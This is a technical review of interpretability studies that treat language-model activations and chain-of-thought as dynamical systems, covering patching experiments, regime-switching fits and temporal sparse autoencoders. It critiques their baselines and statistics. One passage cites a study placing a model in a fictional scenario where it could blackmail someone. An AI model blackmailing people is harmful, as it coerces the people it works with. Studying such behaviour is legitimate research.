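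For 27 of the prompts, the model gave at least two true answers and at least two false ones. For example, given the start of a sentence about the capital of Myanmar, it answered correctly (Naypyidaw) 3 times and incorrectly (e.g. Yangon) 17 times. Using the same prompt for both kinds of answer rules out differences in the question as the cause.

Akarlar then patched eight of these prompts, with three trials each, giving 24 trials for each combination of layer and generation step. The main experiment replaced a vector at the step where the model processes the first token it has generated. A vector from a false run turned a true run false in up to 87.5% of trials (at layer 20), while a vector from a true run corrected a false run in at most 33.3% (at layer 24). Averaged over all layers, the rates were 68.5% and 16.0%.

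For comparison, 10.4% of answers were true when Akarlar resampled the prompts without a patch. Patching a false run with a vector from another false run, or from a true run of a different prompt, gave 12.5% true answers. Akarlar concludes that false answers form a stable basin that is easy to enter and hard to leave.

### The missing baseline

The 10.4% is a rate of true answers, so it is a suitable baseline for correction but not for corruption, though Akarlar compares both with it. The baseline for corruption should be the rate of false answers without a patch, which was high. Across the 27 prompts, 55% of the original samples were false and 32% were true.

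The eight patched prompts probably leaned further towards false answers. Even the eight prompts with the fewest true answers gave 16% true answers in the original samples, so a baseline of 10.4% suggests that Akarlar patched prompts of this kind. Those eight gave false answers in roughly 74 to 81% of samples, depending on how a tie for eighth place is broken. The average corruption rate of 68.5% is no higher than that.

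The patch may still have had an effect, since a true run left alone might have stayed true. But the results are close to what one would expect if a patch only made the model draw a new answer. The model already favours false answers to these prompts, so most new answers would be false whichever kind of run was patched. The asymmetry would then reflect that preference and not the shape of two basins. Patching a true run with a vector from another true run would test this, but Akarlar ran the equivalent control only for false runs.

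The differences between layers are also no larger than chance would produce. If the true corruption rate were 68.5% at every layer, running 24 trials per layer would give a standard deviation of 9.5 percentage points across layers, and the measured value was 9.1. The highest of 28 such results would typically be about two standard deviations above the average, or 87.5%, the same as the reported peak. The same calculation for correction gives a peak of about 31%, close to the reported 33.3%. Akarlar calls the best-layer results exploratory and recommends at least 100 trials per cell.

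Repeated measurements of the same cell, layer 20 at the first step after the prompt, show how noisy the rates are:

| Experiment | False runs corrected | True runs corrupted |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison of layers | 20.8% | 87.5% |
| Comparison of steps | 29.2% | 58–67% |
| Comparison of patch durations | 12.5% | 58.3% |
| Comparison with controls | 33.3% | Not tested |

The reported p-value for correction (0.025) comes from the highest of the four correction rates. The noise also weakens the claim that escaping a false answer requires sustained intervention. Patching four successive steps raised the correction rate from 12.5% to 33.3%, but the single-step results in the table cover the same range.

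### What the text explains

Akarlar also compared the model's next-token probabilities in true and false runs. The probabilities were necessarily identical at the first step, because every run starts from the same prompt. They were usually very different at the next step, with no gradual drift. This is also largely expected, because the runs have usually produced different first tokens by then and so receive different inputs.

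A table that lists, for each word, the probabilities of the next word would behave in the same way. Two runs that start from the same word have identical probabilities until their words differ. Their probabilities then diverge at once because they come from different rows of the table. The table has no state other than the last word, so sudden divergence is not evidence of internal basins. Akarlar acknowledges that the method measures the consequences of the first differing token, not the cause of the fork.

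False answers can also persist because of the text already written. Once a model has written "Yangon", later tokens continue to attend to that word. Patching one vector changes part of what the model stores about the word, but the layers below the patch keep their original keys and values. *How Transformers Reject Wrong Answers* (2026) reports a similar difficulty. Patching any single layer from a correct run into an incorrect one failed to restore the correct token. The paper notes that the processing may be spread over several layers, or that the method may have missed a local cause.

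In preliminary tests, Akarlar removed a direction that distinguished true from false runs, and the model rebuilt the signal within two or three steps. The model could have recomputed the signal from the false text, which was still in its input. A network with one attractor per input would also return after a push, to the state determined by its input.

The evidence from the prompts is weaker still. A linear probe, which predicts a quantity from a weighted sum of the model's internal values, estimated each prompt's rate of false answers before generation began. Its predictions correlated with the measured rates at 0.78. But the correlation vanished within the groups of false-premise prompts and invented topics, so the probe was mostly detecting the type of prompt. Akarlar also grouped the prompts into five clusters and labelled one a "saddle" because its prompts had intermediate rates of false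 answers, but a cluster of different prompts cannot establish a saddle in the dynamical sense.

Two further experiments could test whether an effect persists through the generated text or through a lasting internal state. In the first, the researcher patches a run, lets it produce several tokens, then clears the cache and has the unpatched model recompute it from the text. If the model continues as before, the text is enough to explain the persistence. If the effect disappears, it depended on the altered keys and values in the original cache.

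The second is a version of the replay test. The researcher starts two runs with the same text but different caches, then feeds both the same tokens. If the vectors of new tokens converge, the model has one response to that text. If they stay apart and each recovers from small pushes, that is evidence of coexisting states. The old cache entries will always differ, so the researcher would also have to prevent new tokens from reading them, to check that the difference persists without them.

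### Small differences and sudden jumps

Runs of a language model that start almost identically can diverge even without sampling. Jaca and colleagues studied this in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small model trained to write out its reasoning. They always chose the most probable token, so identical starts would give identical texts. They then added tiny random changes to the prompt's embeddings and compared the resulting runs using several measures of distance, some between individual vectors and others between whole stretches of a trajectory.

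In about 90% of pairs, both runs produced the same tokens at first, and the distance between their vectors could shrink. Once one token differed, the runs quickly moved far apart. This happens because a disturbance changes the text only if it is large enough to change which token is chosen. If the two leading candidates have scores of 5.00 and 4.98, a disturbance that changes their difference by 0.01 has no effect on the text, while one that changes it by 0.03 can replace the token, so that every later step starts from a different text.

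The standard measure of chaos is the Lyapunov exponent, λ, which describes how fast a small distance grows on average:

d(t) ≈ d(0)e^(λt).

A positive λ means that nearby trajectories separate exponentially. Jaca and colleagues fitted this formula to their runs, but the fits were generally poor because the distance grew in jumps, so they also recorded how many tokens passed before two runs first chose different ones. Their results show strong sensitivity to small changes, but weaker evidence for chaos in the strict sense.

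The change to the prompt was also a lasting push rather than a brief one, because its altered keys and values stayed in the cache, where later tokens could attend to them throughout the run. Jaca and colleagues tested the role of attention by restricting each token to a window of recent tokens. When each token could attend only to itself, the runs never separated. With very small windows they separated almost immediately, and with large ones after a delay.

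With windows of intermediate size, both runs generated the same tokens from the start and continued to do so after the altered prompt fell outside the window. The tokens in between could have passed the disturbance on through their keys and values, but any remaining trace was too small to change a later token. This result is closer to a successful return than to chaos.

A system can stay within a bounded region and be sensitive to small changes without having several states to settle into. For example, the map x(t+1) = 4x(t)(1 − x(t)) is chaotic and has a single attractor. It keeps every state between 0 and 1, but a small difference between two runs doubles at each step on average. Runs that start a millionth apart are typically far apart after about 20 steps, and they never settle.

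In the map tanh(2x), the gap between runs that start a millionth above and a millionth below zero initially doubles at each step, as it could in a chaotic system, but the runs then settle at the map's two attractors. Runs that start at 0.5 and 0.500001 converge. When a system has alternative stable states, sensitivity to small differences is concentrated near the boundary between them, and many starting points lead to a few final outcomes. In a chaotic system, small differences keep growing nearly everywhere on the attractor.

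A divergence curve for one pair of runs cannot distinguish these cases. Jaca and colleagues suggest that their runs stay in one "semantic basin" for a while and then cross into another. Testing this would require making many small changes to the same prompt, seeing whether the resulting texts fall into a few groups, and checking whether runs within a group come back together after a further push. Finite answers make the test harder because generation may stop before the runs reach any long-term behaviour.

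Their other measures have the same limitation. In the last layer, the trajectories briefly revisited earlier regions and occupied far fewer than the model's 1,536 dimensions. They also stayed in one region for a while and then left abruptly, often when the text changed subject. These patterns show that the trajectories have structure, but that structure could come from the text.

### Scores from undisturbed runs

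Ugail and Howard (2026), in *Dynamical Systems Analysis Reveals Functional Regimes in Large Language Models*, compared GPT-2-medium under five conditions: reasoning prompts, repetition prompts, very random sampling, and two kinds of damage to the network. They combined two measures from neuroscience, one for long-range correlation in the activity and one for how much its synchrony varies over time. The second measure differed little between conditions, averaging between 0.039 and 0.041.

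The combined score was highest for reasoning and lowest for repetition, but the scores of individual runs overlapped. Ugail and Howard interpret this as continuous variation rather than transitions between discrete states. The conditions also differed in prompts, sampling or weights, so even a clean separation would not have shown that two states coexist.

Other researchers use the term "attractor" without applying a push. In *Latent Trajectory Dynamics in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Dong and Li (2025) grouped the final-layer vectors from generated texts into clusters, which they call attractor basins. The average silhouette score was 0.52, which indicates moderately separate clusters. This score depends on the distances between vectors, not their order in time, so it would be the same for a model that stayed in each cluster for fifty tokens and one that changed cluster at every token.

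## Regimes in a language model's written reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. A chain of thought can run to more than a hundred sentences, so it gives a much longer trajectory than the few dozen layers of a transformer. If a model passes through lasting regimes as it reasons, such as one for calculating and another for checking, researchers may be able to detect them in its internal vectors.

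To build the trajectory, a researcher splits the text into sentences and records one vector for each, usually the residual-stream vector of its last token at a chosen layer. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, argue that a sentence is more coherent than a token and less likely than a paragraph to mix several reasoning steps. The solutions they studied averaged 144 sentences and 4,208 tokens, so one step of the trajectory covers about 29 tokens. The vector is only part of the state because attention draws on all the earlier text, a limitation noted in *The Geometry of Thought* (2026).

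*Metastable Dynamics of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) assumes that reasoning stays within clusters of roughly equivalent statements for long periods and rarely jumps between them. Recordings of real models are needed to test this assumption.

### Four regimes in forty directions

Carson and Reisizadeh (2025), in *A Statistical Physics of Language Model Reasoning*, recorded final-layer vectors from eight models answering questions on maths, common sense and general knowledge. They collected about 9,800 trajectories with roughly 40,000 steps between sentences, or only about four per trajectory. They also discarded the smallest steps as jitter, although a resting state would produce steps that small.

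Carson and Reisizadeh first fitted one linear rule, h(t+1) ≈ Ah(t) + c, to all the steps. It accounted for about 51% of the variation (R² ≈ 0.51). The distribution of the remaining errors' sizes had several peaks, which they took as a sign of separate regimes. They compare the regimes to valleys in an energy landscape, where noise occasionally moves a particle from one valley to another.

In such a landscape, the distribution of the particle's positions has several peaks, but here the peaks are in the distribution of prediction errors. A system with only one attractor for each input can also produce several peaks in the errors. In the earlier example, x(t+1) = 0.2x(t) + 0.8u(t), suppose the input alternates every fifty steps. A single linear rule then leaves errors near zero most of the time and errors of about 1.6 whenever the input changes. If the fit pooled data from the eight models,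 differences between them could also add peaks.

Next, Carson and Reisizadeh projected the errors onto 40 directions, which account for about half the variance, and grouped the projected errors. AIC and BIC, which penalise extra parameters, suggested four groups. They fitted a switching linear model with four regimes, which they interpret as phases such as breaking a problem down, exploring, putting an answer together or failing in a loop.

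The switching model's R² on held-out trajectories was 0.68 in one report of the result and 0.74 in another. In the comparison that gave 0.74, a model with a single regime in the same 40 directions reached 0.58, so switching added 0.16. This gain may be too high, because the paper defines the regime probabilities from the vectors up to the present but computes them with forward–backward inference, whose backward pass uses later vectors. If the predictions used that pass, each regime label already contained information about the vector it was used to predict.

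The fitted switching models carried over better between tasks than between language models. One fitted to Llama-2-70B on school maths had an R² of 0.73 on that task and 0.65 on general-knowledge puzzles, but only 0.48 when applied to Mistral-7B on the same maths.

Carson and Reisizadeh also studied changes of belief. They inserted misleading prompts on twelve themes, including health and conspiracy theories, into reasoning roughly 50 sentences long. After each sentence they asked the model whether the false claim was true and scored its answer from 0 to 1. The scores clustered near 0 and 1. A switching model with three regimes predicted whether a run would end above 0.5 with 88% accuracy for Llama-2-70B and 85% for Gemma-7B. A GRU, one of the gated recurrent networks described earlier, reached 68% and 65%.

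The misled runs had received different text from the others, and the misleading prompts stayed in their context. One would therefore expect two groups of scores even from a model with a single stable response to each input. Some runs resisted at first and then shifted abruptly, which is more suggestive of a boundary between stable states. To test whether two stable states exist for the same input, a researcher would have to give the same misleading text to runs that started with different beliefs and see whether those beliefs stayed different.

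### Base models and their reasoning-trained partners

Harrasse, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Fine-Tuning Induces Persistent Latent Policy States*, asked whether training a model to reason changes its regimes. They compared four base models of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters with versions trained for reasoning. Three of these versions had learned from reasoning written by the model DeepSeek-R1, and the fourth was QwQ-32B. The questions came from GSM8K and SVAMP (simple word problems), MATH-500 (harder mathematics) and MMLU-Pro (many subjects).

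Instead of projecting the vectors onto the directions of greatest variance, they trained a contrastive encoder called CEBRA, which compresses each vector into a short embedding z. In training, it sees a sentence's embedding z, that of a neighbouring sentence z⁺, and several others z⁻ from distant sentences or other problems. It minimises

−log[e^(z·z⁺/τ) / (e^(z·z⁺/τ) + Σe^(z·z⁻/τ))],

where τ sets how strongly differences in similarity count. The loss falls as neighbours move together and the others move apart. Harrasse and colleagues then fitted switching linear models to the embeddings and used BIC to choose the number of regimes.

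The table gives averages over the four benchmarks. The number of regimes in use is lower than the number of labels if the model rarely uses some labels. Self-transition, p, is the share of steps on which the label stays the same. Transition structure measures how far the transition probabilities are from equal.

| Model | Regimes in use, K | Self-transition, p | Transition structure | p − 1/K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
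| Llama-8B, base | 4.60 | 0.70 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| Llama-8B, reasoning | 4.65 | 0.82 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Qwen-1.5B, base | 2.60 | 0.78 | 0.39 | 0.40 |
| Qwen-1.5B, reasoning | 5.30 | 0.79 | 0.61 | 0.60 |
| Qwen-14B, base | 3.00 | 0.78 | 0.43 | 0.45 |
| Qwen-14B, reasoning | 5.80 | 0.77 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, base | 5.25 | 0.74 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| QwQ-32B, reasoning | 5.59 | 0.79 | 0.60 | 0.61 |

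Persistence rose clearly only for Llama-8B. If the chance of leaving a regime is constant, the average visit lengthened from 3.3 sentences to 5.6 for Llama-8B and shortened slightly, from 4.5 to 4.3, for Qwen-14B. Harrasse and colleagues therefore call the increase in transition structure their most consistent finding and describe the result as a broad reorganisation, although their paper's title emphasises persistence.

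The last column shows that transition structure adds little to the other two measures. If staying put is the only transition with a probability above 1/K, the distance from equal probabilities is exactly p − 1/K. This formula is within 0.02 of the reported value in all eight rows. Transition structure rose for Qwen-14B because the model used more regimes, while its persistence hardly changed. The spectral gap does add information. It fell in all four pairs, which means that later labels depended on the starting label for longer.

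The number of regimes is uncertain. Using BIC often gives too many when a model is slightly wrong. It also allows more regimes when there is more data, because its penalty grows only with the logarithm of the number of observations. Reasoning-trained models usually write longer solutions, so some of their additional regimes may be due to the additional sentences. Harrasse and colleagues do not describe matching solutions for length.

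Switching was also no more useful for describing the reasoning-trained models than for describing the base models. On GSM8K and MATH-500, it raised R² over a single linear rule by 0.062 to 0.116 for the three smaller base models and by 0.035 to 0.064 for their reasoning-trained counterparts. The increase was larger for the base model in all six comparisons.

Harrasse and colleagues tracked the change while training Llama-8B on 100,000 reasoning examples. The number of regimes in use rose within the first quarter of training, from five to six on GSM8K and from two to nine on MATH-500. But self-transition decreased over the run, and they suggest it may need longer or fuller training to recover. They propose that regimes persist because rewards for whole solutions favour staying with one strategy. That mechanism could not have acted directly here, because the model learned by imitating written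 examples.

### Persistence from the encoder or from progress

An encoder trained to place neighbouring sentences together could itself create persistence, so Harrasse and colleagues retrained it on pairs of non-adjacent sentences chosen at random from the same solution. Self-transition remained higher in the reasoning-trained model than in the base model in all 12 combinations of three model pairs and four benchmarks. For Qwen-14B on GSM8K, self-transition fell from 0.74 to 0.50 in the base model but only from 0.82 to 0.76 in the reasoning-trained model. The original pairing had created some of the persistence, mostly in the base model, but it does not explain the difference between the models.

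The random pairs still came from the same solution, which rewards the encoder for recognising the problem. A label that depended on the problem would stay the same throughout the solution and wouldn't mark any phase of reasoning. Principal component analysis avoids this difficulty because it uses no pairs. It also separated base from reasoning-trained models, but its regimes were much less persistent.

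Another concern is that this control used five labels for every model, since the paper proves that surplus labels can lower persistence. A fitted model can split one true regime into copies with identical rules and switch between them without fitting the data any worse. When BIC chose the number of regimes on GSM8K, the base Qwen-14B used only 3.6 on average, and its self-transition was higher than its partner's (0.81 against 0.75). With five labels each, it was lower (0.74 against 0.82). The same concern applies to a control restricted to problems that both versions solved, which also used five labels. In that control, self-transition rose from 0.71 to 0.90 for Qwen-14B.

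In a separate control, Harrasse and colleagues shuffled the sentences within each solution before fitting the switching model. For the reasoning-trained Qwen-14B on GSM8K, the average visit to a regime fell from 7.98 sentences to 3.04, and the switching model predicted worse than a single linear rule. The same happened for every model they tested on GSM8K and MATH-500. The regimes therefore depend on sentence order and are more than fixed clusters of vectors.

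Slow drift would also pass this control. Suppose the state moves steadily along a curve during a 20-sentence solution, and a fitted model cuts the curve into four equal pieces. The label stays the same on 16 of 19 steps, a self-transition of 0.84, and the transition structure is 0.60. Both values are close to those of the reasoning-trained Llama-8B, even though the state never settles. Shuffling the sentences would lower the self-transition to about 0.21.

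There is good evidence that vectors change with progress through a solution. In *LLM Reasoning as Trajectories*, Sun, Dong and colleagues (2026) prompted three versions of Llama 3.1 8B to number their steps, and trained linear classifiers to identify each step from the vector just before its marker. For the first step, accuracy exceeded 99% at every layer. On solutions without a prescribed format, the classifiers were 83 to 93% accurate at the best layers, compared with 59% after training on shuffled labels.

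This ordering was already present in the base version, which makes it harder to attribute stage-like regimes to reasoning training. Sun and colleagues found that such training mainly made the approach of the final answer visible in earlier layers. Harrasse and colleagues also found signs that base and reasoning-trained models share structure. When they used a switching model fitted to a base model to predict its reasoning-trained partner's vectors, R² was on average 25% lower than with a switching model fitted to the partner itself. In the reverse test, R² was 17% lower.

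The regimes also match the functions of the sentences. Harrasse and colleagues had another language model label each sentence by function, and one regime in the reasoning-trained Qwen-1.5B contained 78% of the expressions of uncertainty and 68% of the self-checks. This makes the regimes easier to interpret, but it doesn't show that the model has a lasting internal condition, because a sentence that begins "Wait, let me check" would produce a different vector from a line of arithmetic even without one.

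### One step of memory

The switching model assumes that the next label depends only on the current one. *How Hard Does It Think?* (2026) makes the same assumption about clusters of reasoning steps. Under this assumption, the two-step transition probabilities must equal T², where T is the matrix of one-step probabilities. For example, if there are two labels and each persists with probability 0.8, the chance of having the same label two steps later should be 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. A measured share of 0.75 would mean that the next label also depends on earlier ones.

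Harrasse and colleagues measured the gap between the observed two-step probabilities and T², the square of the one-step transition matrix, and compared it with the gap after shuffling the labels. The reasoning-trained models came closer to T² than their shuffled versions, while the base models varied more. This comparison doesn't show that one step of memory is enough. If T is estimated from the shuffled sequence, that sequence also satisfies the T² relation, apart from sampling error, because it has no memory. If T comes from the original order, a smaller gap only confirms that order matters.

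Their second, more direct test used BIC to compare models with one and two steps of memory. The one-step model scored better in most runs for reasoning-trained models. However, BIC penalises the two-step model for its extra parameters. With five labels, one step of memory requires 20 free transition probabilities and two steps require 100. For 1,000 transitions, the penalty for the extra 80 is about 550 points, so the test would miss a moderate two-step effect. The labels also come from a fit that assumes one step of memory, which may smooth out longer patterns.

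Even if the labels passed every such test, the vectors could still depend on much earlier text. Bogdan and colleagues identified attention heads that repeatedly focus on particular sentences at least four sentences back, often ones that state a plan or reconsider a result. Blocking all attention to one sentence changed the predictions in later sentences. A plan can therefore keep guiding the reasoning because it remains in the text, even if no regime preserves it.

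### Swaps, transplants and pruning

To test whether the regimes matter, Harrasse and colleagues kept the fitted linear rules but randomly swapped which label used which rule. Predictions became substantially worse, especially in late layers. The swap changes only the statistical model, so it cannot show what the regimes do in the language model. Swapping the rules would also worsen predictions for the one-attractor system above. Near +1, its correct rule, 0.2z + 0.8, predicts 1, while the swapped rule, 0.2z − 0.8, predicts −0.6.

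A second experiment did alter the language model. Every 20 tokens, the researchers took the base model's current vector, found the nearest regime of its reasoning-trained partner and looked up the most likely next regime. They then pushed the vector in the direction that the rules fitted to the partner associate with that regime. Because the probability of staying in the same regime is around 0.8, the most likely next regime is usually the current one, so most pushes would have tended to keep the model in its current regime.

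They tested this on problems that the base model had failed in all eight attempts. In eight new attempts with the pushes, Qwen-1.5B solved 60% of these problems at least once on GSM8K, 24% on MATH-500 and 22% on SVAMP. Llama-8B solved 46% on GSM8K, 33% on MATH-500 and 28% on MMLU-Pro.

The baseline is zero only because the test was limited to problems that the unaltered model had failed eight times in a row. A model that solves a problem 5% of the time has a 66% chance of failing eight attempts in a row, and then a 34% chance of at least one success in the next eight. Some improvement would therefore occur without any push. Measuring the effect of the push requires a comparison with eight new attempts by the unaltered model, and showing that the regimes matter requires a comparison with random pushes of the same size.

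The regimes may still be useful for choosing between solutions. Harrasse and colleagues estimated how often each regime occurred in failed solutions. Their method, PrefixGuard, starts four solutions, stops each at a quarter of its token budget and continues only the most promising. It then generates further solutions and selects an answer. PrefixGuard beat self-consistency, which takes the most common answer, in 11 of 12 settings. Its average lead across all 12 was 4.5 percentage points.

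Its score combines time spent in failure-prone regimes with several other quantities, so the improvement can't be attributed to the regimes alone. Failure can also be predicted without discrete regimes. Sun and colleagues used vectors from the last steps of a solution to predict whether the answer would be correct before the model gave it. Their classifier ranked a random correct solution above a random incorrect one up to 87% of the time.

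### Recovery after a change to the text

None of these experiments tests whether a model returns to a regime after being pushed out of it once. Sun and colleagues came close by steering solutions back towards the average path of correct ones. This raised accuracy on six-step problems from 75.4% to 83.0%, but the steering itself moved the solutions back. When they steered strongly to prolong the reasoning, the model fell into repetitive loops. To test whether the looping persists on its own, they would have to stop steering and see if it continued.

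Other researchers have perturbed the text itself. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) interrupted nine reasoning models at five points in their solutions. They inserted material such as random characters, an unrelated encyclopaedia paragraph or a false mathematical fact, and let each model continue eight times. The models usually still reached the right answer. Expressions of doubt became more frequent after the interruption, then returned to their normal rate of about 15% of sentences within about five sentences.

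Here the reasoning returns after a push, but the question alone may determine where it returns to. The researchers chose only problems that every model could already solve, so the experiment offered no second stable outcome. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) reports that the response also depends on the kind of push. In a fictional scenario where a model could blackmail someone, inserting a handwritten sentence had no visible effect on the next part of the reasoning in about 25% of cases, compared with 11% for sentences the model had generated in that context. When a model appears to recover from a foreign sentence, the sentence may therefore never have affected its reasoning.

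Paraphrasing the reasoning did have a lasting effect. When von Recum and colleagues had another model paraphrase the text so far, the rate of doubt fell to 6.8% in the paraphrase and was still only 7.6% in the continuation. The original model kept the more assertive style, and its accuracy dropped. The paraphrase stayed in the context, which is enough to explain why the style persisted. But if time is measured in tokens, the text is the state and the question is the fixed input, so two self-sustaining styles under one question could still count as alternative stable states. Inserting a few doubtful sentences into an assertive solution, and a few assertive ones into a doubtful solution, would show whether each style recovers from a small disturbance.

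A model's answers can be studied in a similar way. Bogdan and colleagues selected ten problems that their model solved between 25% and 75% of the time, and recorded a correct and an incorrect solution to each. They identified the point after which more than 98% of new continuations gave the same answer. The same prompt can therefore lead to a right or a wrong answer, and either can become nearly certain before the solution ends. This near certainty may simply mean that the model has finished the calculation and only has to report the result.

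A model can approach an answer gradually. Macar and colleagues gave a model a misleading hint, then moved growing portions of its reasoning into a prompt without the hint and sampled 100 continuations from each. The share of continuations that gave the hinted answer usually rose gradually over the solution, with no single sentence responsible. This looks more like accumulating bias than a jump between regimes, although an average over continuations could also rise gradually as the text approaches a boundary. Small edits to solutions on either side of the point where the answer becomes nearly certain could distinguish the two explanations. If right and wrong answers are alternative stable states, each solution should return to its own answer after a small edit and switch only after a larger one.

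## Following learned features through time

A regime label places a whole vector in one of a few groups. A sparse autoencoder describes the same vector in more detail, as a short list of active features, such as one for neuroscience and one for quotation marks. Plotting these features token by token gives a readable trajectory. However, the standard method ignores token order, and newer methods that use it can make features seem more persistent than they are in the language model.

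### From a vector to a few features

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that researchers train on vectors recorded from a language model. Its encoder turns a vector x into a longer list z of activations, most of them zero. Its decoder contains a dictionary with one direction per feature, and rebuilds the vector by adding up the directions of the active features in proportion to their activations. *Latent Terms* (2026) gives the training loss for one vector as

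‖x − x̂‖² + α‖z‖₁,

where x̂ is the rebuilt vector. The first term measures the reconstruction error. The second is the sum of the activations, weighted by α, and favours descriptions with few active features. Many recent versions drop this penalty and keep only the largest activations. One of them, BatchTopK, fixes the average number of active features over a batch of tokens. Another language model usually names each feature from the texts in which it is most active.

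In *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*, Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2025) joined four unrelated texts: a biology question, a letter by Charles Darwin, an encyclopaedia article on *Animal Farm* and a mathematics question. They plotted the eight most active features of their modified autoencoder at every token. Different features switched on and off near the joins, and in the biology question the activity rose and fell with each answer option. In a similar example with three texts, the top features of a more standard autoencoder flickered from token to token and were active in all three texts.

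### Independence by default

The loss for a whole text is the sum of the losses for its tokens. Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Priors in Time*, draw out what this implies. In Bayesian terms, minimising a penalty is the same as assuming a prior probability that falls exponentially as the penalty rises. If R(z) is the penalty at one token, adding it up over T tokens corresponds to the prior

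P(z₁, ..., z_T) ∝ e^(−αR(z₁)) × ... × e^(−αR(z_T)).

A product of this kind makes the features at one token independent of those at the next. Every factor also has the same form, so the expected number of active features stays the same throughout a text, and shuffling the tokens would not change the loss.

Lubana and colleagues tested both assumptions by comparing the activations of two language models with an artificial signal whose statistics do not depend on position. They measured intrinsic dimension, which is roughly the number of independent directions needed to describe the vectors at a given position. It rose steadily through the text in the real activations but stayed nearly constant in the artificial signal. The correlation between activation vectors a fixed distance apart also depended on their position in the text. The vectors of the preceding 500 tokens accounted for up to 80%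 of the variance of the current token's vector. In a model with vectors of 2,304 numbers, 500 random directions would account for only about 22% of the variance of an unrelated vector.

They also prove that if too few features are allowed to be active for the local dimension of the data, some neighbouring vectors must receive different sets of features. Suppose a state moves steadily around a circle, and the dictionary has eight features whose directions are evenly spaced around it. If only one feature can be active at a time, a plot of the features over time will show eight periods of activity, with an abrupt switch every 45 degrees. The reconstruction would still capture 95% of the squared length on average, so a low reconstruction error does not rule out false switches.

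The prior does not stop features from persisting, because similar vectors still produce similar activations. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik, 2026) measured this persistence in two standard kinds of autoencoder. After a feature became active, the paper tracked how far later vectors still pointed in its direction, as a share of the initial rise above the average. In natural documents, this share fell roughly as the number of tokens raised to the power −0.32. In a control text made of sentences from different documents, the power was about −0.9. By these curves, about 23% of the value at one token remains after 100 tokens in natural text, but less than 2% in the control.

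A self-sustaining stable state in the model should outlast the sentence that started it, even if the next sentences are about something else. In the control, the typical feature's signal soon disappeared, so its persistence in natural documents depends mainly on the text staying on the same subject.

### What the past predicts

Lubana and colleagues propose Temporal Feature Analysis, which splits each vector into a predictable part and a novel part. An attention layer, trained as part of the method, compares the current vector with the earlier ones and builds the predictable part from a weighted average of them. A standard sparse autoencoder then encodes the remainder, which is the novel part. The sparsity rule applies only to the novel part, so the predictable part can be as dense and as correlated over time as needed to fit the data.

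They trained it on a billion token vectors from Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google. On web text, its reconstruction error matched that of a BatchTopK autoencoder. The predictable part made up about 80% of the length of the reconstruction but explained only 17% of the variance, while the novel part explained 66%. The predictable part is therefore mostly a large component that changes little.

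To check this, they divided the activations into slow and fast components with equal energy, and compared each with the features using a similarity score that has a maximum of 1:

| Features | Similarity to slow component | Similarity to fast component |
|---|---|---|
| Predictable part | 0.75 | 0.18 |
| Novel part | 0.19 | 0.75 |
| Standard autoencoders | 0.35–0.37 | 0.54 |

In 50 synthetic stories with clear breaks between events, the predictable part was similar for tokens within an event and much less similar across events. In conversations, it followed a smooth path in a two-dimensional plot, with separate regions for the user and the assistant. Its path scored about 2 on a measure of how much a path winds, compared with 25 to 30 for the standard features.

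A weighted average of past vectors tends to move smoothly even when the vectors jump around, so the smooth paths are weak evidence about the language model. The stories provide better evidence because the positions of the breaks were known in advance. Lubana and colleagues found some further evidence by intervening on the model. They gave it a random walk on a small graph whose nodes were ordinary words, then used the predictable part to move the final vector to another node. The model's next-word predictions changed to match the new node for four of the nine nodes, and no other set of features did this.

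The split also depends on training. In some runs the novel part dominated and the predictable part contributed almost nothing, and the predictable part no longer dominated in a late layer of a Llama model. When Luo and colleagues trained the method on Gemma-2-2B with half as much data, it explained 62% of the variance, compared with 73% for BatchTopK. The method's attention layer added about a billion parameters.

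### Chosen and learned timescales

Bhalla and colleagues keep the ordinary encoder, which reads one vector at a time, but change the loss. They reserve 20% of the features as "high-level" and add a contrastive term like that of the CEBRA encoder described earlier. Adjacent tokens serve as the neighbours, and tokens from other texts serve as the contrast. Without the tokens from other texts, the features could keep the loss low by never changing.

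On Gemma-2-2B, this Temporal Sparse Autoencoder explained 75% of the variance, against 76% for BatchTopK. Linear probes on its features were better at identifying an exam question's subject and which question a token came from, and little or no worse at identifying parts of speech. The result depends on the distance between the tokens compared in training. When a variant for the smaller model Pythia-160M used an earlier token from up to about 25 places back, accuracy at identifying the question rose by 0.11 and accuracy for parts of speech fell by 0.10.

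Luo and colleagues let training set a separate timescale for each feature. Their Persistent Sparse Autoencoder computes a sparse activation a_j(t) for feature j at each token, as usual, and adds it to a running state:

h_j(t) = λ_j h_j(t−1) + (1 − λ_j) a_j(t).

The decoder rebuilds the vector from h instead of a. Training adjusts each λ_j between 0 and 0.999, and a high value helps only if carrying the feature forward improves reconstruction of later vectors. A feature that stops activating loses half of its state in ln(0.5)/ln(λ_j) tokens.

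Most of the learned timescales were very short. For Pythia-160M, the median λ was 0.125, and 95% of features had λ below about 0.445, which corresponds to a half-life of less than one token. The median generally rose with model size across ten models, and was 0.338 for Pythia-12B. A slow feature in Gemma-2-2B that responds to cosmology had λ = 0.918, or a half-life of about eight tokens. Training on sequences of 32 or 512 tokens, or starting from different values of λ, made little difference.

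The slow features are still useful for tracking a subject. Luo and colleagues joined exam questions from different subjects and trained a probe to identify the current subject. Using only the slowest 0.5% of features (about 82), the probe scored 0.79 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. With the same number of random features, it scored 0.54.

Averaging explains part of this success. When Luo and colleagues smoothed the activations of an ordinary BatchTopK autoencoder with λ = 0.9, a probe on all the features improved from 0.79 to 0.91, compared with 0.83 for the persistent version. But the smoothed features reconstructed the vectors very badly, and the subject information was spread over many of them. Learning the timescales instead concentrates most of the information in a small set of slow features and keeps the reconstruction accurate.

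### Flicker and false persistence

A method that processes each token separately can make one lasting state look like many short ones. Suppose a passage stays on one topic for 100 tokens, and the topic's feature is active at a random 20% of them. The feature will be active in about 16 separate bursts, most of them one token long. Counting each burst as a visit to a state would give an average dwell time of 1.25 tokens instead of 100.

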